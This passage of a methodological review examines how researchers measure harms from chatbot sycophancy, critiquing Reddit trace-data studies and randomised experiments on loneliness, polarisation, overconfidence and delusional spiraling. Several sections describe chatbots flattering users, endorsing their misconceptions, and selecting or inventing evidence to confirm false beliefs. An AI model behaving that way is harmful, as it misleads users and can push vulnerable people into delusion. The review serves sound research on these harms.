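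The comparison groups were users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants. The propensity score accounted for how often people posted, their 500 most common words, their emotional and social vocabulary, and how often their posts showed signs of grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. Yuan and colleagues divided the scores into 100 bands and kept the 70 that had enough people from each group. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 chatbot users, 5,657 voice-assistant users and 6,770 other Reddit users.

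Matching reduced the largest difference between groups on any characteristic from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under the usual limit of 0.25. The table shows how many percentage points more the share of posts with each sign rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

| Sign in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
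|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

The increases in loneliness, suicidal thoughts and depression appeared with every comparison group, so one badly chosen group is less likely to explain them. Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posting frequency, for example, rose relative to voice-assistant users but fell relative to the other two groups.

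A more serious problem is that joining a companion forum may itself be a sign of distress. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post from somebody who had been losing friends, felt driven "a bit crazy" by loneliness and wanted to know whether Replika could help. Matching on the previous year's posts would pair this person with somebody who had written similar things but had not just lost their friends. Difference-in-differences doesn't solve this either, because it removes only differences that stay constant, and this one began at about the same time as the chatbot use.

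A small share of such people would be enough to produce the result. Suppose that 1% of posts show loneliness in both groups during the first year, and that one in ten Replika users joined after a bereavement or a break-up. If 7% of those people's posts would have shown loneliness in the second year anyway, and the rate for other users stayed at 1%, the group's average would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 7% = 1.6%. That rise of 0.6 percentage points is about as large as the one in the table, and it would occur even if Replika had no effect.

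The date of exposure is also uncertain. Another paraphrased post describes a Replika that had been a close friend for the past year, so a person's first post may come long after their first conversation. Every post in a Replika forum falls after the exposure date by definition, so discussing loneliness there could raise a person's score even if they had been just as lonely before but had nowhere to say so.

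Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before exposure. Smoothing can hide a sudden deterioration in the last few weeks, when a crisis that led somebody to Replika would appear. They acknowledge that they can't rule out concurrent life events. People who joined the same forums six months later might be a better comparison group, since they were presumably drawn to Replika for similar reasons. Researchers could also compare Replika users with people who joined a forum about loneliness or dating on the same date. Neither comparison would isolate sycophancy, because Replika differs from Alexa and ChatGPT in many other ways.

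### When the comparison year is the one that changes

Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so studies of its release often compare people with themselves a year earlier. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It treated comments from September 2022 to the end of February 2023 as exposed, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November as the dividing date, and compared them with comments from the same months a year earlier. Anyone who commented during the exposed period therefore counted as exposed, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

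The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using phrases that Democrats and Republicans favoured in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". They concluded that after ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning commenters became more liberal and conservative-leaning commenters more conservative, each by about 0.003. They considered this a substantial shift, equivalent to moving a median partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

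Their published coefficients allow a reader to reconstruct the four averages behind the result. For liberal-leaning authors, with autumn 2021 set to zero, they are:

| | September to November | December to February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT year, 2022–23 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 | −0.0001 |
| Comparison year, 2021–22 | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0029 |

The reported effect is the difference, −0.0030. But liberal-leaning authors hardly changed when ChatGPT arrived. Nearly all of the effect comes from the previous winter, when they became less liberal. Conservative-leaning authors show the same pattern in reverse, changing by −0.0029 in the comparison year and −0.0003 in the ChatGPT year. Wang and colleagues do describe their result as a deviation from the earlier seasonal pattern, not an absolute divergence.

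Slant may have shifted in the comparison year because of how they classified authors. They called authors liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning according to their average slant from June to 1 December 2021, which includes all of the comparison year's "before" months. Somebody who happened to write about gun violence that autumn would count as liberal-leaning, then return to their usual mix of subjects in winter. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an unusual score tend to score closer to average next time. Most of this return had already happened by the ChatGPT year.

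Regression to the mean should be strongest among people who comment rarely, because a few phrases can determine their average. The estimated effect was almost four times as large among these less active commenters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, partly because this group's comments became longer relative to the comparison year. But among the group's liberal-leaning members, comments became 3.2 words shorter in the comparison winter and 0.2 words shorter in the ChatGPT winter, so the estimate of about 3 extra words again comes mostly from the comparison year.

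The study also tested false release dates and found no polarisation, but such a test would miss this problem unless it reproduced the overlap between the classification period and the "before" months. Classifying authors on comments from before September 2021 would check for the problem more directly.

Wang and colleagues interpret the mechanism as sycophancy because comments that looked AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of whatever they replied to. They labelled a comment AI-assisted if it was among the 30% that a detector scored as least likely to be human-written. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being human-written, although three of the four seasons in the sample came before ChatGPT existed, so many of the labels must be wrong. AI-assisted comments were also longer on average. A longer reply to a post about gas prices has more chances to repeat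 "gas prices", which would count as a move towards the post's slant whether or not AI helped write it.

The finding that hostility declined is more convincing, because hostility actually fell in the winter ChatGPT was released. The decline could still have another cause, such as the end of the midterm election campaign three weeks before the release.

### How a decline in questions disappeared

Earlier studies reported that people asked one another fewer questions online after ChatGPT's release. One, by Gao and Hahn, compared 17 Reddit advice communities with themselves a year earlier and found 8.3% fewer posts. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* after adding other communities from the same months.

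One study tracked 26 communities where a chatbot could plausibly answer the questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, and 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photographs. It compared December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later to keep seasonal changes from affecting the result. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a rise of about 14%.

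Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 false dates before ChatGPT's release. The average result was close to zero for informational communities, as it should be, but not for other kinds of community. Posts in six "curiosity" communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002), but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, relative to the same hobby communities, for at least five years. Without the false dates, the fall after the release could have been mistaken for strong evidence that people had taken their idle questions to a chatbot.

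Before ChatGPT existed, support communities such as r/GriefSupport and r/lonely were already growing by about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities. Researchers who compared forums about loneliness with forums about knitting could therefore mistake this trend for a double-digit percentage effect of almost any chatbot release. Forums about AI companions may well have trends of their own, and many are too new to test against five years of false release dates.

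The false dates also show that the main result is a little less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Across those dates, the estimates for informational communities had a standard deviation of 0.062 on the logarithmic scale, larger than the reported standard error of 0.043. If the larger number is used as a rough measure of uncertainty, the data would exclude a fall of more than about 7%, which still narrowly rules out 8.3%. Gao and Hahn studied a different set of communities, so drift may not account for the whole disagreement.

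The number of posts could also have stayed steady because chatbot-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this in posts from 2024 and 2025. They compared each group's average AI-detector score before and after ChatGPT, rather than labelling individual posts as human or AI, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. To convert the scores into shares of AI-written posts, they had four language models write posts under the titles of 300 real ones and measured how much the scores rose. The AI-written share had grown by only about 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points for an 8.3% decline to remain possible. For the models whose writing was harder to detect, the margins of error extended slightly beyond 5.1 points.

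### Users of other chatbots

For the April 2025 update, the obvious comparison group is people who used Claude, Gemini or Grok that week. They read the same news, and their exposure to sycophancy stayed the same unless their own chatbot changed too. The products differ in memory, price and the kind of people they attract, but these differences matter less over a few days than over a year, because difference-in-differences removes whatever stays constant.

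A bigger difficulty is the number of cases. According to Adele Lopez's survey, the vast majority of awakened-chatbot cases began with ChatGPT. Suppose that a forum receives 8 ChatGPT cases a day and 1 from all other chatbots. Over four days it would expect 32 and 4. Even if the normal rates were known exactly, the margin of error for the ratio of the two changes would depend on

√(1/32 + 1/4) ≈ 0.53,

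compared with √(1/32) ≈ 0.18 for ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT cases would have to rise roughly fourfold, relative to the others, before researchers could reliably detect the difference. They could reduce this problem by combining many forums.

People also use several chatbots or move between them. If someone develops a belief with ChatGPT, carries the persona over to Claude and then mentions only Claude in a post, researchers would put an exposed person in the comparison group. This makes the groups look more alike and the effect look smaller. Researchers should classify people by the chatbot they mentioned before the update, and separately analyse those who mentioned more than one.

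### Subscribers who kept GPT-4o

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, paying users could soon return to the older model, but free users could not. Comparing subscribers who went back with those who stayed on GPT-5 can mislead, because the first group chose to return and many of them were probably already attached to GPT-4o. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* suggests that regular users had changed after GPT-4o's release. Among posts about using ChatGPT daily or repeatedly, the share that involved personal or emotional disclosures was 16% before the release and 28.8% afterwards.

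It would be better to compare everyone who was already paying on 6 August with everyone who was not, whichever model they later used. This removes the choice of model from the definition of the groups, and fixing the date excludes people who subscribed in order to get GPT-4o back. The estimate then needs adjusting, because only some subscribers returned. If new delusional beliefs fell by 1 per 10,000 less among subscribers than among free users, and 20% of subscribers had returned to GPT-4o, the effect on those who returned would be

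1 / 0.20 = 5 per 10,000.

Comparing subscribers with free users is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends and if subscribing affected beliefs only through access to GPT-4o. The second condition is doubtful because subscribers also had higher usage limits and fuller memory. Forum posts rarely show who was paying, but OpenAI has that information.

### Countries without access

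Companies sometimes release a feature in some countries first. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada, where users received an AI writing tool, with petitions in Australia. The researchers chose Australia because its petitions had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. They measured changes from the week before A/B testing began, rather than the week before the full launch, so that early test users would not count as unexposed. A study of the April update should also use a baseline from before testing, since OpenAI had tested that version on some users before 24 April.

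A ban can remove access suddenly. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers there with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. When the Italian developers lost access, their output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing others' code rose by 9.6%.

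*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban but compared only the four days before it with the four days after, whereas Bonabi and colleagues used eight weeks before the ban, the ban itself and four weeks after. According to Bonabi and colleagues, the 2024 paper found no significant overall effect on output. The two studies also found opposite effects for inexperienced developers, whose output improved without ChatGPT in one and suffered in the other. A short window would be even riskier in a study of beliefs, because delusions may take longer to develop than changes in software output.

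Neither study could isolate sycophancy, because the ban blocked the whole chatbot. The ban also came a year before GPT-4o. Some Italians could have evaded it with a VPN, which hides a user's location, or switched to another chatbot. If 30% did so and kept the same exposure, the measured effect would be 70% of the true one. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they probably mattered little for developers. But people who regard a chatbot as a partner or a prophet might try harder to get around a ban.

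A sycophancy study needs to compare countries where the same chatbot flattered users to different degrees. The delayed release of the memory feature in Europe in April 2025 nearly provided this comparison, but memory may affect attachment without changing how much the chatbot flatters users. Countries where ChatGPT is officially unavailable are a poor substitute, since they usually differ in language, censorship and the forums people use.

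### Service outages

Outages are more frequent than bans and closer to random. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used outages listed on OpenAI's status page to study how ChatGPT affected students' learning. For each question, the researchers calculated how many seconds of outage fell between a student's first and last submission. They estimated how much students relied on ChatGPT from the similarity between their answers and ChatGPT's. Outages served as an instrument, which is a variable that changes exposure but should affect the outcome only through that exposure. If students' grades change when ChatGPT is down, differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to be the reason.

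Using outages as a comparison works for a homework question, which a student may finish in an hour. But someone who has talked to an awakened persona for six weeks will probably still believe in it after an afternoon without ChatGPT. An outage may also affect posting directly, because users who can't reach the chatbot may go to Reddit to complain or to ask whether the persona is safe. Heavy demand can cause outages, so they may cluster around popular launches, when other things are changing too.

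*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested a longer absence by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to a two-week or one-day break. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. The study enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Like a ban or an outage, the break removed useful answers along with flattering ones, so a less sycophantic chatbot might not have the same benefit.

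An outage would be more informative if it affected only the more sycophantic of two models and ChatGPT automatically moved users to the other. Researchers could then use OpenAI's logs to see how the same people's conversations changed within hours, though they probably couldn't tell whether those people's beliefs changed.

### Forums that chatbots do not recommend

If chatbots recommend LessWrong by name, comparing it with a forum they never mention could help show whether they are changing users' beliefs or only directing users to LessWrong. A rise in cases on both forums would be harder to explain by a change in where chatbots send users.

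Finding such a forum is difficult because referrals can grow without anyone trying to attract them. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) measured visits from ChatGPT to two groups of web pages, one of which had been modified to attract more visits. Between January and May 2026, visits grew 6.1-fold for the modified pages and 3.5-fold for the unmodified ones. The ratio of the two is about 1.75, and even that may overstate the effect of the modifications, since visits to the modified pages had already been growing faster between July 2025 and January 2026. A forum that chatbots did not recommend in March may be receiving many of their users by June, so researchers would have to test the recommendations repeatedly.

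Forums also differ in their subjects, rules and moderators, and people move between them. Suppose two forums each receive 100 cases a month, and a new model version redirects 20 people from one to the other. With counts of 120 and 80, difference-in-differences would give an estimated effect of 40 cases, even though nobody new had developed the belief. The total would still be 200, so researchers should report it as well as the difference.

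### Negative controls from the same queue

Comparisons within one moderation queue avoid many of the differences between forums. A negative control is an outcome or group that the exposure should not affect. If it changes anyway, something other than the exposure caused the change. The table shows invented weekly counts for a forum before and after a model update.

| Type of post | Before | After | Growth |
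|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, with a grand claim | 40 | 100 | × 2.5 |
| Ordinary spam | 200 | 220 | × 1.1 |
| Human-written fringe theories | 20 | 24 | × 1.2 |
| AI-written, without a grand claim | 60 | 120 | × 2 |

Spam, such as casino advertisements, can serve as a comparison group because a flattering chatbot should have no effect on it. If spam had also grown 2.5-fold, the likely cause would be an easier sign-up form or a change in how the forum records rejections. It grew by only 10%, which makes those explanations less likely. However, spam is a poor measure of human traffic because much of it comes from automated accounts, which have their own busy periods. LessWrong also handles obvious spam separately, so researchers would need those records from the moderators.

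Human-written fringe theories are a better test of whether moderators had become more alert or press coverage had drawn more eccentric authors to the forum, because either change should also increase the number of human-written theories recorded. But this comparison could mislead if the same people start using chatbots to write. If 10 of the 20 weekly authors did so, human-written theories would fall by half and AI-written ones would rise by 10, without any new authors. Researchers should therefore also count all fringe theories together, whether or not people used AI to write them. In the table, that total rises from 60 to 124.

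The growth in AI-written posts without grand claims shows the effect of easier writing. Their number doubled, and the same growth would have raised posts with grand claims from 40 to 80 a week, which leaves 20 a week unexplained. Those 20 may understate the effect of sycophancy, because a chatbot that tells users their productivity tips are brilliant will also encourage them to post. When the exposure also affects the comparison group, subtracting that group's growth removes some of the effect along with the confounding.

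Researchers should choose these controls before looking at the counts, or they could keep whichever one gives the answer they expected. The comparison would still be biased if chatbots recommended the platform more often for grand theories than for other posts. Human-written theories might reveal part of this bias, since some people who write without AI still ask a chatbot where to post.

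## Randomised experiments on sycophancy and what they add to trace data

Comparisons in trace data depend on assumptions that researchers can only partly check, such as parallel trends. Random assignment removes the need for most of them. If researchers randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one, the two groups will on average be equally lonely, interested in mysticism and likely to have read about AI delusions, and they will also be similar on traits that nobody measured. Chance can still make the groups differ, but researchers can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

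Experimenters also know what each person was exposed to, which forum records rarely show, because they write the chatbot's instructions and save its replies. They can ask people what they believe before and after the conversation.

However, random assignment doesn't make the participants or the conversations typical. Most of the experiments on sycophancy used paid volunteers, and many lasted only a few minutes. Someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up, and researchers could not ethically keep flattering a participant who was becoming delusional. The 19 donated chat histories described earlier average more than 20,000 messages each, whereas a conversation in one of the largest experiments had about nine.

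### Willingness to repair a conflict

People who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the comparison group did and were less willing to make amends. Across three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found such effects after a single conversation.

The size of the measured effect depends on what the comparison group talked to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the comparison chatbot was anti-sycophantic, so the experiment does not show how either chatbot compares with no chatbot. Suppose that people who had not used a chatbot would rate themselves 4 out of 7 for being in the right. The gap between the two groups would be 25% if the flattering chatbot raised this rating to 5 and the other chatbot had no effect. It would also be 25% if the flattering chatbot had no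 effect and the other chatbot lowered the rating to 3.2.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In their experiment on conflicts, which had 1,099 participants, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because blaming someone else is different from refusing to apologise. But it suggests that part of the gap in the earlier experiments may have come from the comparison chatbot's criticism.

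### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory of sycophancy with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule.

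The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of the chatbot. The table shows four of them.

| Sequences the chatbot provided | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

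People who received only agreeable examples clearly became more confident in their guess, even though most of them were wrong, and the ordinary chatbot had a similar effect. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Random sequences led to far more discoveries than the ordinary chatbot did, but the difference in discoveries between sequences that fitted the guess and those that contradicted it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

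The fifth version praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share in the group with the ordinary chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, this difference may also be due to chance, but there is no sign that compliments made the task harder, and selective evidence seems to have mattered more.

More participants left early from the random-sequence group, where final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1%, compared with 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Uneven dropout weakens random assignment because the people who stay in each group may no longer be comparable. Dropout probably doesn't explain the difference in discoveries, though. Even if a fifth of the random-sequence group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have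 been about 24%.

### Accuracy in a harder task

A number puzzle gives people little reason to care about their first guess. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students a more realistic problem. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve a faulty machine-learning program with a chatbot's help, then did the same with a second program and a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The order varied, and each student used both chatbots, so the researchers could compare the same person under both conditions.

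Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, the latter not significantly different from zero. They asked both chatbots a similar number of misconceived questions and relied on both to a similar degree, but the sycophantic one led them to spend much more time following bad advice.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program on a scale from −100 (confidently wrong) to 100 (confidently right). After adjusting for their initial answers, sycophancy lowered the average score by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less often. The same model implies a reduction of about 4 points among frequent users. The number of statements that students judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = 0.62), so most of the measured difference was in how confident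 students were in their answers.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Some thought they had asked the second chatbot worse questions. Research based on forum posts can miss sycophancy, because users who can't recognise flattery won't report it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary chatbot's sycophancy would hurt performance. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The corrective chatbot was therefore unusually well informed, and the sycophantic one had instructions to agree with mistakes that the separate model had already identified for it.

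### Choices with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a group that made decisions without a chatbot, which lets us separate the effect of sycophancy from the effect of having a chatbot to consult. The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each person ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

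Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, a computer then randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap between people with opposite leanings should widen.

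| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap, although it mostly argued for what the user already wanted. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect compared with no chatbot (p = 0.34), but it left the two groups nearly 0.2 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. Extra sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit of advice without making choices more extreme than they would have been with no chatbot. A comparison of chatbot users with non-users would have missed this lost benefit.

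The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and made people more confident in their decisions. In the number puzzle, confidence had risen without any improvement in accuracy. This may be because the chatbot controlled all the new evidence in the puzzle, whereas in the decision tasks it could supply facts and arguments that the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from these while discounting the flattery they have come to expect. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did.

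The experiments give conflicting results on whether flattery makes people come back. Cheng and colleagues found that it did. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in the decision experiment liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people enjoy about as much flattery as chatbots already provide but find more of it irritating. Making chatbots more sycophantic might then do little to lengthen conversations.

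### Three weeks of repeated conversations

Studies of single conversations can't show whether effects build up over time, so Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. Their preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

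Several other measures did not change significantly:

- time spent with other people;
- intellectual humility, or how willing people are to admit that they might be wrong;
- how understood people felt by other humans;
- how favourably people rated themselves compared with the average person.

The sycophantic group felt more certain of their views after a conversation than the challenging group, but not significantly more than the neutral group, so the result again depends on the comparison group. Certainty did not rise over the three weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that flattery steadily makes people surer of themselves. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

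The researchers erased the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot could not build on earlier ones. But in many reported cases of delusion, a persona or theory developed over weeks. The trial is therefore better evidence about repeated advice than about a continuing relationship with a chatbot.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, a 28-day experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It is often cited in discussions of sycophancy, although it did not vary sycophancy. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial.

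The researchers randomly assigned people to communicate with ChatGPT by text, through a voice with an engaging personality, or through a voice with a more distant and professional one. They also randomised whether people discussed set personal topics, set practical topics, or whatever they liked. This gave nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

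On average, participants were less lonely at the end but socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no control group to show whether the same changes would have happened without it. People who used it for longer were lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users became more dependent. But nobody randomised the amount of use, and participants who started with less social contact tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so heavy use may partly have been a result of isolation rather than its cause.

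Some of the comparisons between groups are also less reliable than they look. Voice users had better results than text users once the researchers adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, but the type of chatbot could affect how long people talked. If an engaging voice kept lonely people talking, comparing voice and text users with equal usage would lose the balance that random assignment had created.

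The trial can't isolate sycophancy because the researchers varied the chatbot's tone, not how often it agreed with users. People in the voice groups could still use text. The results are evidence about voice, topics and emotional reliance, but not about what would happen if OpenAI made the same chatbot less sycophantic.

### How an ideal reasoner could spiral

None of these experiments followed anyone into a delusion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how one might develop in the same kind of ideally rational user that Batista and Griffiths imagine. The imaginary user begins undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In the simulation the claim is true. The user and the chatbot then exchange messages for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

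1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
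4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. One report against vaccines raises an undecided user's belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. The user is then more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, which brings more evidence for it. Once reports against vaccines outnumber those in favour by 12, the user is 99% sure of the false claim, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral.

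They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), but they happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered (π = 1). Even at π = 0.1, they were significantly more common than at π = 0. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so the feedback between user and chatbot added to the harm from false statements.

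Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. The chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points away from the truth is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who voices the false opinion would therefore receive support for it 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot.

The researchers also simulated users who had been warned that the chatbot might flatter them. These users did not know how often it did so and estimated the rate from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was so frequent that users tended to detect it and stop trusting the replies. Warned users had more trouble with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that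 invented them, probably because selection was harder to detect.

Users who were warned generally learned how sycophantic their chatbot was, but an unlucky few still became certain of something false. So people could discount flattery successfully on average, as Conlon and Schwardmann propose, while some came to serious harm.

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require poor reasoning, but its percentages are not estimates of how often spirals happen, because they depend on settings the researchers chose. These include a user who starts undecided, hears from nobody else and discusses one question for 100 rounds. Most people would not start out undecided about a claim such as their chatbot being a god. Someone who gave that claim a 1% chance would at first voice it in only one round out of 100, and would need 23 more reports for it than against it to become 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues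 acknowledge that spirals are less common when the user starts closer to the truth, and hearing from a friend who disagreed would make them rarer still.

Their estimate that real chatbots have a π of 50–70% is also very rough. It comes from a test of medical and mathematical questions, which doesn't measure how often a chatbot selects evidence to support a user's delusion over a long conversation.

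### Moderation records as the outcome of a trial

Experiments usually end with a questionnaire, but researchers can instead follow participants back to the forum where they normally post. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, did this in seven large Reddit communities. Their chatbots, which were not sycophantic, talked to people who had posted insults or threats and tried to persuade them to behave better.

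The researchers invited users after moderators had removed one of their comments and software had rated it as toxic. About 12%, or 893 people, agreed to take part without payment. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. The chatbots' approaches included telling stories, appealing to the community's rules and asking people to reflect on their behaviour online. Because the control group had also volunteered, willingness to take part could not explain a difference between the groups.

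For the next four weeks, the researchers recorded how toxic each person's comments were, how often they posted and whether moderators removed any more of their comments. In the second half of the trial they also recorded whether Reddit suspended the account. None of these measures differed significantly between people who had talked to a chatbot and the control group.

The trial could have missed a moderate effect. Its first phase had 396 people in four groups, or about 99 per group if they were equal in size. If half of the control group had another comment removed, the trial could reliably detect a difference in a chatbot group only if its share was at least about 20 percentage points higher or lower. Combining the chatbot groups gave a more precise estimate, but still no significant effect.

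In the second phase, users reflected on their own behaviour in about a third of the conversations in which they replied, and some promised to change. But those who reflected did not improve measurably more than those who did not. So what people tell a chatbot, or a researcher just afterwards, may be a poor guide to what they later do on a forum. The same caution applies when participants say they are less willing to apologise after a flattering conversation.

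A similar trial could study sycophancy without exposing anyone to extra flattery. With the moderators' help, researchers could invite new users whose posts about an awakened AI or a great discovery had been rejected. They would offer a randomly chosen half a conversation with a chatbot that examined the idea critically, then count how many users in each group submitted the same claim again. The moderators should not know which group each user was in. Researchers should also count all later posts, because users who leave the forum also stop resubmitting claims.

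Experiments can also help researchers decide what to look for in existing traces. In the number puzzle, agreeable evidence raised people's confidence in guesses they already held, so researchers could code how certain a post's author sounds as well as what the author believes. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering might therefore lead to fewer posts asking for advice and more announcing a discovery, and counting the two kinds of post together could hide both changes.

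### From volunteers to rare delusions

One argument for applying these results to delusions is that a small change in the average can have a large effect at the extremes. Suppose that people's conviction in some grand idea follows a bell curve, and that 1 in 10,000 have strong enough conviction to count as delusional. If sycophancy raised everybody's conviction by 0.2 standard deviations, a change barely noticeable in an average volunteer, the number of delusional people would more than double, to about 2.2 in 10,000. Heavy users might move further, since they receive far more flattery than anyone in a short experiment.

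This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions, that flattery affects everyone equally and that delusions are just very strong ordinary beliefs. Many of the people in the published case reports were also short of sleep, taking drugs or already ill. A student who is too sure about a faulty program will usually change their mind when it fails, whereas people with delusions often keep them despite contrary evidence.

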